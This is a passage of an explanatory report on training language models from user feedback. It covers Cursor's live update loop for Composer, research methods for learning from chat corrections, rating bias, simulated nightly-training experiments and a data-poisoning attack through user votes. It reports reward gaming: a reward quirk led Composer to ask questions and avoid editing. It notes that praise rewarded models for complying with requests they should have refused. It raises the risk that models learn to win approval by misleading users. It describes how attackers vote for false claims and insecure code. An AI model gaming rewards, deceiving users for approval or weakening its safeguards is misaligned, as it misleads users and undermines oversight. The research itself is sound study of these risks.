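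Every experiment in the live loop also takes up some of a real person's time. Cassano pointed out that the method can only improve a model that is already good, because people will not use a bad one and it would receive no feedback. Dzhulgakov called the method a "cherry on top", which is fair on the published evidence, since the live loop adjusts a model whose abilities come overwhelmingly from elsewhere.

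### Testing and releasing a checkpoint

Before each release of Composer, Cursor runs the updated model through sets of tests to check whether it has become significantly worse at any task or behaviour. One set, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the engineers' own coding sessions. In an example from the technical report, a program reports that it has failed after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The model has to find the cause using the code and logs that also contain unrelated warnings. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. Cursor also tests behaviour, such as whether the model leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question.

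Such tests are useful only while the answers stay out of the training data, which is hard to ensure when the tasks come from a company's own code. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data for that later model accidentally included an old snapshot of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. In a loop that releases a model every few hours, the same mistake could let a worse checkpoint through before anyone noticed. Tests for significant regressions can also miss small ones, which may add up over many releases.

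RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the Tab loop. After online training, the final check is an A/B test with users, and the new model goes into production only if they accept more of its suggestions than the original's. This can catch faults that no engineer thought to test for, provided those faults immediately lead users to reject suggestions.

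Releasing a large model quickly is an engineering problem. Composer 2 has just over a trillion weights, and a full copy is about a terabyte. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so Cursor sends only the differences, which compress to a few gigabytes, according to the technical report. Dzhulgakov said that the transfer usually takes less than a minute, and that the server then pauses for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights. Cassano said that the live loop uses the same system.

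### What the live loop achieved

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported results for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, and an A/B test is a good way to measure them because both groups use the product at the same time. The first two are small. If they are relative changes, a starting rate of 80 edits kept in the code out of every 100 would rise to about 82, and a starting rate of 10 dissatisfied follow-ups out of every 100 would fall to 9.7. Jackson and colleagues don't report starting rates, sample sizes, margins of error or how many cycles the improvement took.

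The causes of these improvements are also unclear. People may complain less because they wait less, so some of the fall in dissatisfied messages may have come from speed rather than better code. The first two measures are also close to the signals that the loop trains on. Their improvement is good evidence that the loop can change the behaviour it targets, but a short A/B test can't show whether the code contained fewer bugs a month later. There was also no comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training in simulation, so the value of using live data remains unmeasured.

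### Monitoring and rollback

Some problems appear only after release. Cursor's monitoring once showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, because a quirk in the reward made asking the user a question safer than editing. The engineers changed the reward. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not have been enough, since further training with the same reward would probably have led to the same behaviour.

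When an update is at fault, the obvious remedy is to restore an earlier version. Jackson and colleagues don't describe how to do this, but storage should not be an obstacle. If each update takes 5 gigabytes and Cursor releases five a day, a year of updates comes to about 9 terabytes. Even if live updates were ten times as large, Cursor could keep every version, whereas ByteDance's Monolith saves its full training state only once a day.

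Choosing which version to restore is harder. A five-hour cycle can produce more than 30 checkpoints in a week, and a fault that users report on Friday may date from Monday. After a rollback, the loop has to collect new data from the restored checkpoint, because reactions to the withdrawn versions are no longer on-policy. Restoring the model also does not fix the faulty code that customers have already accepted into their projects.

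### Longer tasks

In March 2026 most sessions were short enough for Composer to receive feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would be less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

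A clear verdict on a whole task may not show which step deserves the credit or blame. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the job. The mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore added a short written hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trained Composer 2.5 to respond without the hint as it did with it. Cursor used this method in the main training run, but the problem would be at least as serious with live users, who judge only one attempt at each task.

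For agents, the interval between updates also can't usefully be much shorter than the tasks. If a task takes eight hours, a five-hour cycle ends before anyone can judge the result. The company could train only on finished tasks, but that would favour quick and easy ones. It could also wait for the late results, as Monolith does with purchases, but those would come from an older checkpoint. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out stable settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer.

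### What Cursor's later models add

The company's accounts of its newer models contain very little about live training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, also from March 2026, describes reinforcement learning only in simulated sessions. But Cassano said a few weeks later that the company was updating the model from users' reactions and shipping a new version every few hours. A company's report on how it built a model can evidently leave out how the model is changed afterwards.

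The same caution applies to later models. The announcement of Composer 2.5 in May describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, but doesn't mention a live loop. Grok 4.5, which Cursor built with SpaceXAI and released in July, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. This is learning from use, but the announcement describes it as part of an ordinary training run. Neither Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* nor its *Presentamos Grok 4.7* mentions live updates.

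In a talk presented in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes a slower way for user feedback to change a model's weights. Users rate responses and write comments, and A/B tests show which checkpoint they prefer. The company uses this evidence to find weaknesses, then designs tests and training tasks to address them in the next model. User feedback therefore influences which tasks the next model trains on, but the training rewards come from the tasks themselves, for example from whether a program passes its tests.

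SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that the product was now called Grok Build. The five-hour loop is well documented for the spring of 2026, but there is no comparable evidence that it was still running at the end of the year. If it was, it was most likely used for the Composer models. Robinson called Composer 2.5 the most popular model in Cursor, and in July Cursor said it would keep offering that model and release more of that size.

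## Can a model learn from ordinary conversations that nobody scores?

Unlike programmers using Tab, chatbot users seldom accept or reject an answer outright. Most never press a rating button, and asking them to would interrupt what they are doing. But when an answer is poor, their next message often shows what was wrong with it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users tried a request again and included feedback, while 1.25% of messages were praise. After the fifth turn, the share of messages that repeated a request with feedback was 83%.

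These messages are awkward to train on. They contain no score and seldom contain the answer the model should have given. A user may also point out a mistake, state a preference and make a new request in the same message. Suppose a user asks an assistant for an email telling a client that a report will arrive on Friday. The assistant's draft begins "Hey! Just a quick note" and gives the day as Monday. The user replies, "I said Friday. Make it more formal. And what should I call the report?"

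Researchers have proposed several ways to train corrections like these into the weights, and each would learn something different from this exchange.

### Rewriting the poor answer

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. In one version, the model uses the follow-up to rewrite its own answer. Here it would produce a formal email that says Friday. Training then makes the rewrite more likely, relative to the original, as a response to the first request. The technique is called direct preference optimization, and it adjusts the weights to maximise:

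log σ(β[log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the rewrite and y⁻ is the original. The model in training produces each with probability π, and a frozen copy of the starting model produces each with probability π₀. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply σ responds. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and σ is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the square brackets contain log 4 and, with β set to 1, σ rises to 0.8.

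The model also receives a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations. If this user had often asked for formal writing, the persona would include that preference, and the model could learn to write formally for people with that persona rather than for everyone.

The other version needs no follow-up, so the model could learn even if the user had left after the first draft. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them based on the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the training pair.

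To test both versions, Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on WildChat conversations. They held back the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often o3 preferred the Llama model's answer when that model had the user's persona.

| Training | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
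|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| New answers written without the user's feedback | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| Scores that ignore the persona | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| Scores that use the persona | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

Feedback helped, especially with personalisation, but about two-thirds of the overall gain from rewriting (16.0 of 23.6 points) appeared without it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of answers to general requests, feedback made almost no difference. After an adjustment for length, the model trained on guided rewrites won 35.2% of comparisons and the one trained on unguided answers won 34.7%. Ten human judges preferred the two new models to the original Llama about 73% of the time, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra training.

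The method also relied heavily on filtering. Users didn't score these conversations, but a reward model scored the rewrites, and Jin and colleagues discarded any that scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. Guided rewrites raised the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it.

Jin and colleagues used only stored conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. A complaint could therefore refer to a fault that the new answer didn't have. For example, a user's "I said Friday" would correct nothing if Llama's answer already had Friday. In a live product, every follow-up would concern the model's own answer, which is a good reason to expect better results. Jin and colleagues expect them too, but left a live loop to future work.

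In another test, on maths problems, the method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users were simulated and pointed to errors that human annotators had already found, so their feedback was more reliable than real users' would be.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports a less encouraging result from a similar experiment. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, either with the complaint included or from the request alone. They then trained small models to imitate the new answers. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised the score of one model, Vicuna-7B, from 6.38 to 6.86 on short questions. On longer and more complex requests, it lowered the score from 27.97 to 23.38, below the 26.0 the model scored before this training. One possible reason is that the complex requests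 were already clear, and training a model to guess what users have left unsaid may make it follow explicit instructions less closely.

Part of the disagreement may come from the automated judges that both groups used. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. According to an automatic check, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. But when a stronger model compared the two revisions in cases where only the one with feedback had fixed the problem, it chose that revision 34% of the time.

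That figure is not very reliable, because the automatic check agreed only weakly with human reviewers on real conversations. On answers the researchers deliberately corrupted, where agreement was much better, the judge chose the fixed answer 54.6% of the time. That is still poor and suggests that automated comparisons can understate the value of feedback. But the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show that a model trained on the feedback would have improved.

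### Rereading the answer in hindsight

A second answer isn't strictly necessary. In the method that Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose, the training system runs the model over its original draft twice. The first time, the model has only the request. The second time it also has the user's follow-up, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. Each time, the model assigns a probability to every token in the draft, and the method compares the two:

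A = log π(token | x, o, h) − log π(token | x, h)

Here x is the conversation up to and including the request, o is the user's follow-up, and h is the part of the draft before the token. When A is negative, the token looks less suitable once the follow-up is known, so training makes it less likely, and when A is positive, training makes it more likely.

The model could not have used the follow-up when it wrote the email, because the user wrote it in reaction to that email. By the time of training, the record contains the request, the draft and the follow-up. The same model can then act as its own teacher. The teacher has no greater skill than the student, only the extra message. The training objective is to make the student, without that message, behave like the teacher with it:

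L = Σ KL(π(· | x, h) ‖ π(· | x, o, h))

The sum runs over every position in the draft. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. Each update changes the student's probabilities while the teacher's stay fixed. This method is called self-distillation, and Cursor's written hints for Composer 2.5 use the same principle.

Suppose the email could begin only with "Hey" or "Dear". The model assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 given the request alone, and 0.2 and 0.8 given the follow-up as well. The divergence at this position is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. A is −1.39 for "Hey" and +1.39 for "Dear", so training shifts probability from "Hey" to "Dear". Later in the email, it would likewise shift probability from "Monday" to "Friday". It would barely change the probability of "report", which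 the follow-up hardly affects. A single bad score for the whole draft couldn't indicate which words to change.

The user's question about a title should have little effect either. When Kleine Buening and colleagues tried follow-ups unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic problem after a request for an email, the values of A were close to zero.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected for signs of feedback. These supplied about 50,000 examples, each with a context, an answer and a follow-up. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, improved on all five measures, by between 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points. A smaller version, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding requests. This method, too, works better on selected data. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B gained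 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 on the difficult requests.

These were also stored conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was not on-policy, and the Qwen models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. Imitating the stored answers would not explain the gains, because training Qwen3-4B to do that cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite effect in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, when they applied the same method to 15,000 real exchanges, also from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5% to 41.8%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 82.6% to 79.8%. They trained an adapter, used a different selection of conversations, and were comparing the method with one of their own, so this isn't a clean replication. But it suggests that the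 benefit depends on details of the data and training that nobody has yet identified.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In tests on subjects such as maths and coding, self-distillation helped only when the teacher was stable and the tokens it passed on were reliable, and gains in one subject could come with losses in another. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) tries to address this instability in a system designed for live use. It turns a user's reply into both an evaluation and a hint about what to change. Among the possible hints, it picks the one that makes the teacher's likely next tokens overlap most with the student's, and it limits any token's influence on an update. This runs on a separate server, so the agent can keep answering requests.

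Kleine Buening and colleagues ran a repeated loop with simulated users. A second model played someone who liked concise, casual summaries. After 50 interactions, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. The loop can evidently work when someone has a steady preference and keeps expressing it. Feedback from real users is much less usable. When Li and colleagues had a model assess the first piece of feedback on each task, it rated 97.0% of simulated feedback as fully usable, but only 50.4% of feedback from real people.

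### Keeping the comment in the prompt

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses comments in almost the reverse way. The model learns to produce an answer when given the request and the comment that answer received. The faulty email would become an example of what to write when the expected comment is "wrong day, too informal". When the model is in use, the developer instead puts praise in the prompt, such as "accurate and suitably formal", and the model writes the kind of answer that would receive that comment.

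After several rounds of training on its own new answers, a Qwen model averaged 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, up from 27.0%. Ordinary training on numerical rewards reached 38.4%. The method still relied partly on scores, because the researchers used correctness to choose the first set of examples and numerical scores to find comments that counted as praise. All the feedback came from GPT-5-nano, and in a separate comparison, accuracy was 2.5 points lower when it imitated casual users rather than expert reviewers. Because there were no real users and most maths problems have a definite answer, the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for disagreements over the tone of an email.

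### Turning experience into lessons

The methods described so far treat each exchange separately. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* describes a way to learn from many sessions together. The model reads records of its own use one at a time and adds lessons that might help in future to a running list. From the email exchange, it might write "check that dates match the request" and "use a formal tone with clients". A frozen copy of the model then receives the lessons in its prompt and acts as the teacher. The student, which doesn't see the lessons in its prompt, writes its own new responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The developer then deploys the student and repeats the process.

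The researchers tested this on two text games whose rules they had removed from the instructions. In Frozen Lake, the player has to cross a small grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, the player has to push a box onto a target. The table shows how often a Qwen model with four billion weights solved new Sokoban puzzles after one round.

| Material | Included in the prompt | Trained into the weights |
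|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Raw records of play | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Written lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |

Training on the raw records achieved almost nothing, so the improvement came from writing the lessons. Lessons also worked best for the model that wrote them. On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion weights reached 31.1% after training on its own lessons, but only 22.7% after training on lessons from a larger model.

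Each new version of the model played the games and supplied the next round of data. But the games were simulated and always gave accurate feedback on whether a move had worked. Their rules were also the same in every session, so the training process could pair any record with any set of lessons and the lessons would still be true. With human users, a lesson learned from one person, such as "use a formal tone with clients", could end up shaping emails for another whose clients are old friends. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can draw sound lessons from conversations, and its method can't determine which users a lesson applies to.

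### Where should a correction apply?

Li and colleagues tried to solve part of this problem. Their system first uses a frozen copy of the model to split a user's reply into separate points. It then checks whether every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy each point. "I said Friday" passes because the request gave the day, so the system labels it a "Fix". A formal tone would suit the email but isn't essential, so it is a "Spec". The question about a title doesn't affect how to write the email, so it is a "Null", and the model learns nothing from it. The labels depend on the request as well as the wording of the reply. If the user had originally asked for a formal email, "Make it more formal" would have been a Fix.

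The system then trains two adapters. The Generalist learns the Fixes by self-distillation, which changes the model's default behaviour. An extra term in its objective discourages other changes. The Specialist learns from the Specs. Given a new request and the Generalist's answer, it either leaves the answer alone or gives brief guidance for one revision. For example, it might suggest a more formal tone for another client email but leave a birthday invitation unchanged.

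Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the points in real conversations as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Nulls. If those labels are right, fewer than one point in five should change what the model does by default. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported a much higher share, 47.9%, for feedback that should apply to everyone. But they counted whole pieces of feedback and used a looser standard, since a change can suit everyone without being essential.

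Li and colleagues compared different ways of handling the Specs after training on real conversations.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: IFEval | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval | Ministral 3 14B: IFEval | Ministral 3 14B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 44.5% | 65.9% | 63.8% |
| Fixes only | 84.4% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Fixes and Specs, both in the Generalist | 82.9% | 44.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
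| Fixes in the Generalist, Specs in the Specialist | 86.4% | 47.7% | 69.7% | 66.4% |

Training the Specs into default behaviour removed nearly all the benefit of the Fixes for Qwen but made little difference for Ministral. A separate Specialist gave the best scores for both models, though some of that advantage may come from the chance to revise an answer. The Specialist also had to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. Without examples of such answers, Qwen's IFEval score dropped to 72.2%, about ten points below the untrained model's.

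These benchmarks measure the general quality of answers and don't directly test whether a preference learned from client emails stays out of birthday invitations. The labels are also imperfect. A second model checked a sample of labels from real conversations and disagreed with about one in six. A preference mislabelled as a Fix would become part of everyone's default.

The Specialist is also limited because it receives the request and the answer, but not the user's identity or history. It could learn that client emails are usually formal, but not that one team names its database columns with underscores, unless something in the request revealed it. The personas that Jin and colleagues use can include such details, but they are text in the prompt, much like the stored notes in a coding assistant.

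Li and colleagues also tested two rounds of updates. They trained Qwen3-8B on one set of stored feedback, had it answer new requests, and trained it again on the reactions to those answers. Its average score on a benchmark of learning from feedback rose from 49.2 to 53.1 after the first round and to 54.9 after the second. The second round used on-policy data, as a live product would, but the users were again simulated. With real users, far more of the feedback would be unusable, and a mistake in the first round could affect the answers that people react to in the second.

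## How far can users' feedback be trusted?

Feedback can mislead a learning system even when users are honest. Few users respond, those who do aren't typical, and people often thank a system that has failed them, sometimes because they haven't noticed the failure. Other users set out to corrupt a system, as Tay's attackers did. Firms have to deal with both problems, and fixing one can make the other worse.

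### Who leaves a rating

Users usually rate no more than a few per cent of answers, and dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests and answers 800 of them well. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company receives 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the answers were good.

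The same 36 ratings could come from a much worse assistant. If it answered 444 requests well and every user had a 3.6% chance of responding, it would again receive about 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes this as a problem with two equations and three unknowns. The company knows how many ratings of each kind it received, but not the true quality or the two response rates, and collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help.

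Researchers tested a correction on about 10,000 interactions from a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, adding simulated user ratings. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped interactions by topic and started from rough estimates of the two response rates missed by 4 to 13 points. Similar models without useful starting estimates missed by 22 to 33 points.

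The correction therefore depends on knowing how users behave. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating the response rates from the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, assuming that about half of all answers are good. In the example above, that method would give an estimate of about 50% only because it assumed that figure. A company would do better to have people check a random sample of answers, which Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend as a test of the result.

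This bias matters less when a company only compares two versions of a product, because it affects both. It matters more in training, because the topics that attract ratings supply most of the updates. In one production system that Morandi had earlier helped describe, some kinds of interaction were over 28 times as likely to draw feedback as others. The system's ratings implied that 34% of answers were good. The corrected estimate was 83%, though that figure depends on the correction.

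### Reading reactions in a chat

Users comment in conversation far more often than they leave ratings, but somebody has to interpret the comments. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations. They agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini, which they used to label a larger set of conversations, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

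People also find it easier to agree that a message is a reaction than to agree on what it shows about the answer. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations, reports that human annotators who judged the quality of interactions agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.13. The sample was only 149 conversations, but such low agreement suggests that a chat log often doesn't show whether the user was satisfied.

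Training a model on users' praise could weaken its safeguards, even if the software identified every compliment correctly. Requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

The researchers also tried the simplest way to use such feedback, making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. This lowered Vicuna-7B's score on complex requests from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data, and to 21.3 with conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. A weaker model, Mistral-7B, improved on short questions, but much less than when it learned to imitate new answers from GPT-4o-mini.

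### Nightly training on users' reactions

Most experiments cover one or two rounds of training, so they can't show whether small errors build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) followed 127 simulated "lives", each of a small language model that worked by day and trained at night. Most lasted 14 days, and the longest lasted a year.

The main experiments used a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights. Training left these weights fixed and changed only an adapter. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a simulated user asked for a product and reacted to the result. A judge then chose which attempts became lessons. Overnight training made the model more likely to repeat these lessons and recent ones from earlier nights. Regular tests on 50 other tasks scored how well its purchases matched the requests, from 0 to 100. The model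 started at about 13.

The first experiment compared ways of choosing the lessons, with five lives for each.

| Who or what chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own record of whether the purchase was right | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model, reviewing its own attempt | 27.0 |
| The model, reviewing its attempt with the user's comments | 23.1 |
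| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then declined. On day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's comments and 45 with them, but a week later every one of them was below its own day-7 score. (One of these lives crashed early, so Kongsilp left it out.)

More time did not help. Five models that judged themselves with the user's comments ran for a full year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three models at 0. A single model that learned from the shop's record scored 61 on the last day. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, but the models declined with all four.

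The user's verdict produced at most seven lessons in two weeks, but none was a failed attempt. Three of those five models reached scores between 54 and 61, and the other two stayed close to their starting scores. A few correct lessons could evidently be enough to improve a model.

### When "thank you" means no

A real product will sometimes misread users' verdicts, so Kongsilp trained a separate model to interpret their reactions. This model receives the request and the reaction, but not what the shopping model did. Its weights stay fixed, so the shopping model can't influence how it is judged. The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly. Shopping models that learned from its interpretations averaged 39.7 on day 14, against 16.1 for those that judged themselves.

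Kongsilp then introduced users who behaved more like people. Some gave vague replies, some left without a word, and some gave up politely. With a second version of the reader, two of five models reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had learned from between one and three failed attempts that the reader had mistaken for successes. In one case, a user wanted a pair of loafers and the model bought nothing. The user left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the reader gave this its highest score, with 92% confidence.

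One or two bad lessons could do so much damage partly because the skill was simple. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of learning from the shop's record, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better. It had mainly learned to finish the purchase, and a lesson in which it bought nothing taught the opposite habit. Models that relied on a reader also had no more than six lessons on the first night, so one mistake could make up most of their training. Models might take longer to learn a subtler skill, and longer to lose it.

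The third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction gave a clear verdict on the result. If it didn't, the model learned nothing from it. On recorded reactions, this version mistook 1.0% of the cases where users gave up or complained politely for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because Kongsilp wrote the third version's instructions after seeing the earlier failures and included an example almost identical to the shopper's farewell.

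Four of the five models that used this reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single exchange in which the user politely gave up. By day 60, the four had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. They received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models that used the shop's record. The shortage of lessons may explain the decline, although some models in the earlier experiments had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes limiting a model to two lessons a day chosen from the shop's record, which would help to show whether the shortage is the cause.

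Using a larger model to interpret users' reactions wouldn't necessarily stop polite dissatisfaction from being mistaken for approval. Qwen3-32B, which labelled the training data for the second and third versions, classified about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, even though it had written them.

Kongsilp also compared 97 two-week lives from the WebShop experiments. Models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to finish lower, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This correlation exaggerates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed gives the judge almost nothing but failures to choose from. Much of the correlation also comes from differences between judges, and it was weak among self-judging models alone.

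The first night is a fairer test because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 that relied on a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven finished between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it never received any lessons.

### Results the user cannot see

In the shop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and the third version of the reader chose the lessons.

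Of the chosen conversations, 80% were failures. In one, a customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights, and thanked it warmly even though it hadn't completed the task. The system reading the customer's reaction was 99% confident that the customer was satisfied, and it was right. But the customer wrongly thought the task was done, and even a perfect reading of users' reactions can't reveal failures they don't know about.

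Over 30 days of learning from customers' thanks, the larger of two models, with 1.7 billion weights, went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Bad feedback can't explain the whole drop, because the same model fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes involved airline bookings, and the model became worse at other kinds of work. The gap between 4% and 13% could be chance, since each group had only three runs. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after learning from true successes and 2% after learning from thanks. The smaller model also got worse with both kinds of feedback, but it did slightly better overall with thanks than with true successes.

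These experiments used very small models and only simulated users. A larger model may judge its own work better, and real people may be more or less polite than Kongsilp's shoppers. The problem of hidden results should depend less on these details. People who ask an assistant about a tax rule often don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to tell a correct reply from a convincing mistake. A model could also learn to win approval by misleading people, which would be a separate danger.

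### What a complaint can add

Don-Yehiya and colleagues are much more optimistic about feedback. Some of their evidence comes from answers they deliberately damaged, so they knew exactly what was wrong. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about subjects such as programming and maths, and introduced small faults, for example by deleting an essential detail or reversing a condition. Gemini 3 Flash then tried to repair the answers with different amounts of help.

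| What the feedback told the model | Answers repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no feedback) | 86.3% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% |
| How to fix the problem | 95.6% |

Even a bare statement that something was wrong helped a little, and the smaller Qwen3-8B gained much more from every kind of feedback.

The researchers also found that models have trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves. They showed Gemini pairs of revisions by Qwen, with only one revision in each pair fixing the fault. Gemini chose the right one in 87.7% of cases when it could fix the original answer without help, but in only 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Users can therefore supply information that a model lacks and that another model may not recognise as useful.

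This need not contradict Kongsilp. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed praise from their data and concentrated on complaints, while Kongsilp's models learned mostly from attempts that a user appeared to approve. Unlike "Thanks, that's great", a specific complaint such as "you deleted every account, not just the inactive ones" points to something that a person or program can check. It seems reasonable to give detailed complaints more weight than approval, especially when the user can't see the result. But the complaints about damaged answers were accurate by design, and the study involved no training.

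### One user's votes

In most studies of deliberate corruption, often called data poisoning, the attacker can write the examples that a model trains on. A chatbot's users have less power because the model writes the answers, and users can only write requests and vote on the results. Companies have tended to assume that everyone else's votes would outweigh one person's, and that training on votes mainly affects a model's tone.

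*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested those assumptions. An attacker words questions so that the model sometimes produces a false claim and otherwise a true one, then votes only for the false one. The company later trains on those votes along with ordinary feedback. If the attack works, the model repeats the false claim to people who have never seen the attacker's questions.

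The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights, and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The researchers tried to teach the model about an invented animal, false financial news, and an unsafe way of writing code that connects to websites. They tested the model first by having it choose between a sound answer and the attacker's version, then by asking it open questions.

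| What the attacker promoted | Chosen from two options | Produced in reply to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect at this scale |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect at this scale |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that relied on such a test would probably have missed the attack.

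The insecure code is the most worrying result because it appeared in ordinary answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples in the invented-animal data were poisoned, the model repeated the claim in only 16% of open answers.

The attack also depended on the training method. The main results came from a method that uses separate upvotes and downvotes. With direct preference optimization, which compares pairs of answers, the researchers reported an effect of 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers. This is much weaker than the main results, though the researchers call it comparable. Ordinary users' limited power also weakened the attack, since an attacker who could write the training examples directly got the invented animal into 93% of open answers.

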